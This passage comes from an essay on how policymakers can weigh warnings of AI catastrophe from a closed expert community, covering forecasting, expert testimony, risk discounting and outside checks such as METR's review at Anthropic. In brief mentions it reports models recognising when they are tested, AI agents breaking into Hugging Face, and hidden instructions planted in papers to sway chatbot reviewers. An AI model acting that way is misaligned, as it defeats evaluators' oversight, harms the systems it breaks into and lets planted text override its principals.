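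Different starting assumptions probably explain more. The concerned experts' starting point was a probability of 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3, while the median sceptic's was 0.1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 999. To reach the concerned experts' starting point, the median sceptic would need evidence that multiplied those odds by 333. By the sceptics' own estimates, the hypothetical METR finding they were asked about would multiply their odds only about tenfold. They would need two or three independent findings of that strength, and the eight weeks of conversation didn't provide any evidence that strong.

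*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, supports this explanation. It breaks down arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, and traces much of the dispute over existential risk to different beliefs about facts and causes. People on both sides wanted AI to benefit humanity. But finding that the two sides start from different assumptions does not show whose assumptions are correct.

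The sceptics' distrust of long arguments is harder to assess. One commenter on FRI's summary pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong anyway, and that when an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a very strong sign that it is weak. The case for nuclear winter also had many steps, and outside checks supported some of them while others are still disputed. One useful test from the comments is whether the concerned experts trust long arguments on other subjects or make an exception for AI.

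The commenter who distrusted long arguments also thought the two sides had unequal stakes. If people who work on AI safety are right, they would be among the most important people in history, and they could lose much of their sense of purpose by giving up the belief. A superforecaster who raised their estimate from 0.1 to 2 per cent would lose very little. This is a fair reason to discount the concerned experts' confidence somewhat, but it is speculation about motives, and in the study those experts were the ones who changed their estimates.

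Outsiders are insular too. Blake, one of the sceptics, complained that the other side "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Yet the question the sceptics found most informative was about other superforecasters' opinions. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that mostly closed within two years, where assuming that little will change is usually right, and many of them start from the same kind of historical base rate. They resemble Barnett's chicken-sexers, who had never met but all used the same method. If starting from base rates fails for a technology without precedent, it will fail for most superforecasters at once, as it seems to have done when they forecast the mathematics medal for 2035.

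## How should an outsider weigh a warning from a closed community?

The superforecasters and the concerned experts were still far apart after months of argument, so a minister can't just wait for them to agree. She could judge the issue herself or judge the people who testify about it, a distinction made in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. Philosophers have mostly studied how to judge the people, because experts' training gives them such an advantage over laypeople. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use for this, and insularity affects some much more than others.

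| Kind of evidence | What the layperson looks for | Effect of insularity |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Who answers objections and who leaves them standing | Small, if outsiders can follow the reasoning |
| Agreement | How many other experts take the same side | Severe, because members' errors are correlated |
| Appraisal by other experts | Degrees, posts, prizes and ratings | Severe, if members award them to one another |
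| Interests and biases | Who gains if people believe the claim | Moderate, because a shared bias is hard to spot |
| Track record | Whether earlier predictions came true | Small, but there may be few predictions to score |

A layperson who can't assess two experts' premises may still notice that one rebuts every objection while the other has no reply. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and warns that a well-coached witness can look equally impressive. The sign is weaker when a community has rehearsed its arguments and its critic is new to them, so an outsider would learn more by watching its members answer a critic who has had as long to prepare.

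Degrees and certificates are another form of agreement, since established experts grant them to trainees who have learned what those experts consider fundamental. Admission to the AI Alignment Forum depends on the trust of existing members, so an outsider can infer little from it except that those members approve. A professorship in computer science is a more independent credential, but it doesn't certify knowledge of catastrophes.

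Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious than one expert's conflict of interest, because it leaves the layperson with no unbiased expert in that field to consult. For example, a research community might habitually exaggerate its evidence to compete with neighbouring fields for funding.

Track records may be the best evidence, because outsiders can check predictions they couldn't have made themselves. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Somebody who keeps getting such questions right must know something that others don't, and friends or funders can't change the results. Nobody can check a prediction of extinction this way, but the people who make one usually predict nearer events too. AI experts gained some credibility by forecasting AI progress better than the superforecasters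 did, and Sagan lost some when his forecast about the Kuwaiti oil fires proved wrong. Accurate forecasts should add credibility only to the part of the argument they tested, which for AI is the pace of progress.

### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman and thinks anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to trust. She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of a field, and gives much more weight to people who regularly publish in the field's peer-reviewed journals. She counts conflicts of interest, selective use of data and misrepresentation of opponents as signs of dishonesty. She also judges experts by whether they hold themselves accountable to other inquirers. They fail this test if they refuse to share data without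 good reason, take their ideas to the press before their peers have seen them, or keep repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it.

Insularity mainly corrupts the top of Anderson's ranking, where a person's level depends on citations, grants and prizes from colleagues. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objected that the ranking gives power to whichever group has captured it. Cormick and Edelsztein (2026), in *Scratching where it doesn’t itch*, reply that if the capture is only local, scientists elsewhere can still criticise the group. But those scientists must be willing to look, and the reputation trap that Price describes may keep them away.

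The test of accountability works better, because outsiders can see whether a community releases its data and answers its critics. But a community can fail this test and still be right. The climate scientists at East Anglia withheld data, yet Russell's team rebuilt their temperature record and found it sound. When a community fails the test, the minister has reason to demand a check but not to reject the claim.

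Anderson advises laypeople to accept a conclusion once the vast majority of "diverse inquirers" have converged on it, and to suspend judgement until then. A community whose members trained together and share a funder is not diverse in her sense, even if it is unanimous. Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun about the danger from AI, so her advice would be to suspend judgement. A minister who does so still has to choose a policy, because doing nothing about the danger is also a decision.

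### Discounting a warning

She can make a rough estimate without deciding whether the community is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

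The overall risk estimate is the average of the estimate if the argument is sound and the estimate if it isn't, weighted by the chance of each case.

Suppose a community puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. A minister thinks its argument has a 25 per cent chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 0.5 per cent if it were unsound. Her estimate should be 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.005 × 0.75 = 0.05375, or about 5.4 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

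| Change to the example | Resulting risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4% |
| Chance of soundness is 5%, not 25% | 1.5% |
| Chance of soundness is 50% | 10.3% |
| Community says 5%, not 20% | 1.6% |
| Community says 100% | 25.4% |
| Risk if the argument fails is 0.1%, not 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Risk if the argument fails is 5% | 8.8% |

However confident the community becomes, it can't raise the minister's estimate above 25.4 per cent unless it gives her better reasons to think the argument is sound. The risk if the argument fails hardly affects her estimate while that risk is small, so she needn't worry about whether it is 0.1 or 0.5 per cent.

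An outsider should account for insularity when estimating the chance that a warning's argument is sound, because a flaw is more likely to survive where few outsiders have looked for one. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating that chance by separating the argument's background theory, the model built on it and the calculations. If the minister thought the chances that these were adequate were 60, 50 and 85 per cent respectively, the whole argument would have about a 25 per cent chance of being sound. Even a careful profession can get any of these parts wrong. For example, biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48, instead of 46, for more than 30 years.

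A second argument for the same conclusion raises the estimate only if it could be sound even if the first is not. Suppose the community produces another argument that also implies a 20 per cent risk and has a 25 per cent chance of being sound. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.75², or about 44 per cent, and the estimated risk rises to 9 per cent. If both depend on the same doubtful premise and fail together, the estimate stays at 5.4 per cent.

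The formula treats an argument as either sound or unsound, but a real argument can be wrong in detail and roughly right in its conclusion. The inputs are also guesses. Still, using the formula makes people who disagree say which input they would change, and it prevents the common mistake of treating a doubtful argument for a large risk as an argument for no risk.

### The same discount for reassurance

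Ord and colleagues devised the method for cases where experts say a danger is negligible, and their main example is particle physicists judging the safety of their own machines. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, some people feared it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space without destroying the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

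That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark, a cosmologist, and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left on a destroyed planet to report its destruction. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held even though the argument for it was flawed.

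CERN's 2008 safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger because each argument covered the possible failure of the one before. Physicists argued that any black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and revealed any danger. If they were neutral, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. According to Johnson, Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote this analysis, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure too small to include the chance of a mistake in the analysis.

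Ord and colleagues asked how sure people would need to be that the experiment was safe. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so if society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure and called for a further study by people from several disciplines.

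Their conclusion depends heavily on that last probability, which they admit is the hardest to estimate. A flaw in a proof of safety does not create a danger, and most things with badly argued safety reports are safe. Someone could reasonably think that a planet-destroying accident was far less likely than 0.15 per cent even if the physicists had made a mistake. But that would be a separate judgement, which the physicists' calculation can't support.

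Ord and colleagues also allowed for error in their own reasoning. In their standard example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion, and allowing for error in the report raises it to about one in a million. If their own reasoning had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, the risk would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. Doubt about a closed group's reasoning can therefore multiply a tiny, reassuring estimate by a thousand, though the result may still be tiny, while in the minister's example it cuts an alarming estimate to roughly a quarter.

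### Are the numbers fit for policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would object to putting the community's 20 per cent into any formula. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has caused no extinctions, and the disappearance of other species is weak evidence about whether people will lose control of a machine. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from physics and thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government. The third is personal judgement, but in the 2022 tournament the judgements of the upper quarter of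 AI experts and the lower quarter of superforecasters differed by a factor of at least 100.

In their view, a good forecasting record doesn't make these judgements credible, because exaggerating rare dangers hardly worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

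Those enormous numbers arise because almost all the imagined questions concern events that aren't rare. If the same forecasters were tested only on very unlikely events, the exaggeration would show up quickly. Suppose someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance each. If those forecasts are right, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that none of the events happens. Organisers could run such a test, but it would still show only how people judge the chances of rare events in general.

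Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, partly because of selection and partly because people in the "bit insular" safety community now use high estimates to signal commitment. They argue that a democratic government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that "a forecaster said 10 per cent" is a poor explanation. This is their strongest point, because it would hold even if the forecaster were right. If governments must use any estimates, they prefer the superforecasters', but the experts later scored better on AI, which gives little support for that preference there.

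Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that everyone who discusses the future makes forecasts, including people who use words like "negligible", which listeners interpret very differently. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has an interest in defending forecasting. Her best example is that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restricting AI development would probably increase the existential risk. That claim compares two probabilities, so it needs as much justification as the numbers they reject. One of their readers argued that if the risk is so uncertain, governments should want policies that work whether it is high or negligible.

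Relying on historical frequencies also requires judgement. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that any estimate should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct. But under Bayes's theorem, a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. And as with the collider, no one could have survived to observe any other frequency.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. No large trial could have shown who was right, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch on a freezing morning, and refusing to use the engineers' number would have meant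 using the managers' number instead.

The minister can accept much of what both sides say. She shouldn't quote 5.4 per cent to the public as if someone had measured it. She can use it privately to see which of her options would still make sense if the figure were ten times too high, and she can publish the reasons behind it so that others can challenge them.

### From belief to decision

How much the estimated probability matters depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a precaution would reduce its probability by a tenth. The precaution is then worth $1 trillion times the probability of catastrophe.

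| Cost of the precaution | Probability needed to justify it | If the risk is 20% | If it is 5.4% | If it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Act | Act | Act |
| $100 billion | 10% | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| $500 billion | 50% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

The minister and the community can agree on the cheapest and most expensive measures even if their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of four. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. But some of these policies will not be enough if the danger is real, so the minister still has to address the dispute about probability when considering measures of intermediate cost.

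She can pay for an independent check before taking those measures. Without one, she should decline the $100 billion precaution, because at a risk of 5.4 per cent it is worth only about $54 billion. But if the community's argument is sound, which has a 25 per cent chance, the risk is 20 per cent and the precaution is worth $200 billion. A perfect check would give her a one-in-four chance of a net gain of $100 billion, so it would be worth up to $25 billion.

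Real checks make mistakes. If this one would approve 80 per cent of sound arguments but also 20 per cent of flawed ones, its value falls to about $6 billion, which is still thousands of times what Berkeley Earth spent on the first phase of its temperature study. A friendly panel that would approve the argument whether or not it was sound would be worth nothing, however little it charged, because its approval couldn't change her decision.

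She should take the $1 billion precaution even if the argument is unsound, so checking the argument has no value in that case either. People who ask for more research before every cheap safeguard are delaying for no benefit.

Waiting for an answer also delays any precaution. If the danger is spread evenly over 20 years and the check takes two, the precaution will come too late for a tenth of the danger. The value of a perfect check then falls from $25 billion to $20 billion, so she should still wait. If most of the danger falls within those two years, she may have to act on the argument as it stands, or take a temporary measure while others examine it.

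Temporary measures suit an outsider who is unsure of a warning, because she can undo them. The biologists' pause of 1974 delayed research by some months, and NIH later relaxed its rules in stages as people became less worried. In 1976 the American government could have stored its flu vaccine instead of giving 40 million injections that it could not take back. The same reasoning can favour a delay in publishing a powerful AI model, since a developer can release it later but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. But people who wanted to use the model lose out during the delay, and a temporary rule can outlast its purpose if an agency or a company comes to depend on it.

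False alarms and missed dangers need not count equally. Price cites the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms, where doctors treat many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. By the same reasoning, an outsider can reasonably tolerate more false alarms when a warning of catastrophe would lead to an investigation than when it would close down an industry or take away people's freedom.

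### Can a large enough threat always demand attention?

If the loss in the example were $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, every threshold in the table would fall to a tenth of its value, and even the $500 billion precaution would be worth buying at 5.4 per cent. A closed group could exploit this by exaggerating the disaster. In the extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so large that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying.

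Price accepts that this is a reasonable objection to the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. He answers by relying on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and adds that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Relying on their expertise is partly circular when the community is closed, because its members supply the probabilities and an outsider can't tell how far to trust their judgement.

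Ord and colleagues offer a better reply when they consider whether their method would forbid someone to drop a pencil. Dropping the pencil could conceivably destroy the world, but not dropping it could just as conceivably do so, and without a plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. A group that wants action has to explain why the disaster it warns of is more likely if the government ignores its advice than if the government follows it. Advocates of restricting AI have to explain this too, since Narayanan and Kapoor think the restrictions would make things worse.

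The minister can also limit the size of the loss she considers. If she counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to 0.008 expected deaths and doesn't deserve her time, while a 0.1 per cent chance amounts to eight million. She can then reject Pascal's mugging, in which a huge imagined loss outweighs its tiny probability, without dismissing more serious warnings. People who think the loss of future generations would be the worst part of extinction can reasonably call this limit arbitrary, but they still need some way to avoid basing every decision on made-up numbers.

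An outsider should spend the same amount on a first review of each warning, however large the alleged disaster. Any group that can describe a mechanism and name a step in it that outsiders could test would get a modest independent review, and further money would depend on how the claim fared. A group can easily predict more deaths, but it would find it much harder to make a hostile reviewer's experiment come out in its favour. The rule would treat some true warnings unfairly, because a real danger may have no step that anyone can test in time.

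## Which outside checks on AI risk arguments exist or have been proposed, and how independent are they?

Governments have created two international panels, a nonprofit has staff working inside an AI company, and researchers have proposed codes, prizes and citizens' juries. The independence of each check depends on who chooses the checkers, who pays them, what they may see, whether they can publish disagreement, and whether they set the test before seeing the results. The timing matters because people who choose the standard afterwards can make almost any result look like a pass.

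### Two international panels

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 governments and international organisations nominated advisers to the writers. The British government chose Bengio and provides the supporting staff, but the writers decide the content. They summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

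The report uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The 2026 edition concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities this would take but were getting better at some of them, such as working without supervision. It reported that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It also noted that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

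This account is milder than the AI risk community's most worried members would give. The wider group of contributors may have corrected an exaggeration, or the writers may have included only what nearly everyone could accept, as climate scientists did when they left the acceleration of ice sheets out of their sea-level projections. The edition also came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

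Critics can reasonably object that the chair is one of the best-known people warning about AI. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second. The writers are also limited to summarising existing research. Bo and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition itself called for better evidence, including records of the harm from deepfakes and experiments on manipulation by AI.

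The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their task is to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year, without prescribing policy. The United States voted against the appointments and called the panel an overreach by the UN.

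No single donor or company could fill the UN panel with its allies, so the panel is harder to capture than most bodies in the field. But its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so it can't fully examine any route to loss of control that involves weapons. Bengio also belongs to the panel, so if both bodies eventually reach the same view of loss of control, the minister should count their agreement as less than two independent opinions, just as she shouldn't count Turco three times on nuclear winter.

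Neither body has to say in advance what evidence would raise or lower its assessment. A literature summary helps identify which steps in an argument experts dispute, but it doesn't put the argument to a test it could fail.

### Is the climate panel a good model?

People who want an equivalent of the IPCC for AI usually admire its broad membership and open review, which it strengthened after the InterAcademy Council's criticisms. Both would help, but the IPCC assesses published research, and much of the data behind that research is public. Muir Russell's team could rebuild the global temperature record in two days because it could download the thermometer readings. People outside an AI company can't download what they would need to check its claims about unreleased models.

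Access to unpublished evidence can change a reviewer's conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Someone looking only at the company's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed. That argument fails once the internal models are included. A panel restricted to public evidence could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion, however carefully its members were chosen.

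Speed is another difference. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full set of reports, while the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, has already needed short updates between its annual editions. An AI panel would therefore need someone who could look inside the companies and report back quickly.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best-known candidate for an outside check is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the European AI Office. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and workspace.

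METR had already begun studying whether Anthropic's research was speeding up, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, people may have less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public evidence was an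 index that combines models' scores on many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An index that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

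The third row shows why it helps to fix an analysis in advance. A researcher who wanted to report either hardly any acceleration or nearly a tripling could have found a defensible method for doing so. The fourth row could mean either that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, making the recent jump look too large, or that it tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have been working about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon. *Anthropic is rapidly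 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports some disagreement within METR's team.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks.

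An outsider therefore knows the verdict and has a general description of the reasons, but has to trust the people who saw the evidence, much like someone listening to a closed community. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result, but METR did not fully control the review if Anthropic could cancel parts of it.

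Redactions mattered less in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. The November study, by contrast, dealt with how Anthropic improves its models, which is what its competitors would most like to know. Companies may often be least willing to publish the most useful evidence about the pace of AI research.

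### Can METR disagree with its host?

METR has publicly criticized Anthropic more than once. In a May review of one of the company's risk reports, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used AI, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

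Another review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accompanied the November assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but denied that the pace had doubled. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a doubling and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the private indicators.

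On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models rather than anything it had observed, so it is unclear whether METR's review influenced the decision. Still, readers of the two reviews learned something that Anthropic's public report had left unclear.

The finding of rapid progress is harder to weigh. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes their report more believable. But the result wasn't clearly against Anthropic's interests. It strengthened the case for safeguards, and Anthropic's chief executive had been calling for slower development since September. It could also have appealed to investors, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

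### METR's friends and funders

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they let it use their models for free. Its staff are less independent of them. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, all of which have ties to effective altruism. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which was founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee. Christiano later became head of safety at the American government's AI standards centre, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

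METR has disclosed many of these ties. It says that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In the November assessment, it said that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

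Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks a similar rule might disqualify METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The comparison is weak on authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

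Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion, but it can't do this kind of work without access that Anthropic controls. METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. After an earlier review for Anthropic, in 2025, it also warned that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

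Anthropic's other evaluators have different weaknesses. Accenture, a large consultancy, is much further from the AI risk community, but it has been Anthropic's business partner since 2025 and earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's models. SecureBio specialises in biological threats, so it can judge those well but has less to offer on other dangers.

For the minister, METR is a better check on what Anthropic says about itself than on the AI risk community's argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. METR might be too gentle with Anthropic because of friendships with its staff, and too ready to see danger because of shared beliefs about AI. These biases could partly cancel out in a given report, but outsiders can't tell whether they have. METR was also asked only whether research is getting faster, not whether faster research will lead to a catastrophe.

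Outsiders can check METR's work when it publishes its methods. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's best-known measurement, which tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people. The article notes that 66 of the 170 tasks take a person 30 seconds or less, and argues that METR should have led with its results on more realistic tasks. Readers can judge this objection because they know what the tasks were. They can't check the redacted evidence from Anthropic in this way. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said when METR's team moved in that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

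### A code for alignment research

In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed eight principles that would make such checks routine. Under *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures and conflicts of interest, match the strength of their claims to the evidence, and keep a record of what they don't know. They would also preserve their data for others, invite people to attack their results, and keep speculation separate from fact. For any major safety claim, they would have to commission at least one hostile replication by an independent team.

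The requirements increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea would only have to label conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and list uncertainties, while someone whose claim will justify releasing a model or passing a law would have to follow all eight principles. Navaie is mainly concerned with researchers who claim that a system is safe, and thinks they should bear the burden of proof. But a warning that a government uses to justify restrictions would also belong in the strictest category, so the same rules could apply to both warnings and safety claims.

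Navaie also proposes rules for secrecy. Researchers could publish everything, publish with redactions, share sensitive material only with approved outsiders, or delay its release. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer would have to sign each restriction, describe who might misuse the material, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Critics could appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members would be new. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have kept its secrets from competitors, but it would have needed an outsider's signature and a stated date or condition for reviewing the redactions.

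To find out how often alignment researchers already do these things, Navaie examined ten papers.

| What Navaie looked for | Papers | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results for worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 | 17–69% |
| Openness about data and methods | 1 | 2–40% |
| An independent check of the central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| A serious discussion of remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
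| Complete reporting of results | 1 | 2–40% |

None of the ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to disprove its central claim. Navaie argues that citing such checks therefore can't be common. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited one, there would be only about a 6 per cent chance that none of ten randomly chosen papers did.

The pilot's result is suggestive, but the sample was tiny and Navaie coded every paper alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. A confidence interval doesn't account for coding mistakes. The measure may also be too strict, because a paper can't cite a replication done after it is published. The result can't show that alignment research is unusually bad without a matching sample from another field, and Navaie thinks independent replication is rare in mainstream AI too. A study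 of at least 30 papers, with an outside second coder, is under way.

Four of the ten papers reported worst cases because of their topics. Three were about attacking models and one was about robustness, and worst-case tests are central to both subjects. The other six did not report worst cases. However, nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, which is more candour than a reader might expect from a closed community.

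Navaie also tried a fuller scoring system on eight papers. Agreement between coders was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that people can apply the code fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that following the code leads to truer conclusions. The code still needs work, since its eighth principle is about separating fact from speculation in one table and about helping decision-makers in another. Its largest practical problem is that a laboratory adopting it alone would publish more slowly than its rivals. Navaie hopes journals, funders and companies will adopt it as a mark of rigour.

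### Referees, replicators and paid critics

A less ambitious proposal is for the AI risk community to submit more of its work to established conferences and journals, where editors choose the referees and the referees usually gain nothing from a favourable review. Many safety papers are already reviewed this way, but the broad arguments for catastrophe rarely are.

Peer review can be less reliable than its supporters claim. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had two committees separately judge 882 submissions. The committees disagreed on about 23 per cent of them, and each would have rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. Referees may also be too busy to read carefully. Transformer reports that ICML, another major conference, condemned the use of chatbots to write reviews and banned authors from hiding instructions in their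 papers to make chatbots review them more favourably.

Acceptance at a conference is therefore weak evidence that a paper is right. Review might still help by forcing authors to explain themselves to strangers, since the field has so much private vocabulary. The community's main objection is that review causes delay, which has some merit in a field that moves this quickly. But authors could post a paper immediately and have it reviewed afterwards, so that policymakers would at least know which claims had held up under review.

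Replication is a stronger check, because the replicators collect new data. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They published their plans in advance and used much larger samples than the original teams. They reproduced 13 of the results, and the effects were on average about half as large as first reported. Funders could pay teams that have never worked with the original researchers to repeat the most influential experiments on AI behaviour in the same way. This would test some steps in the argument for catastrophe but would not settle whether its conclusion is true.

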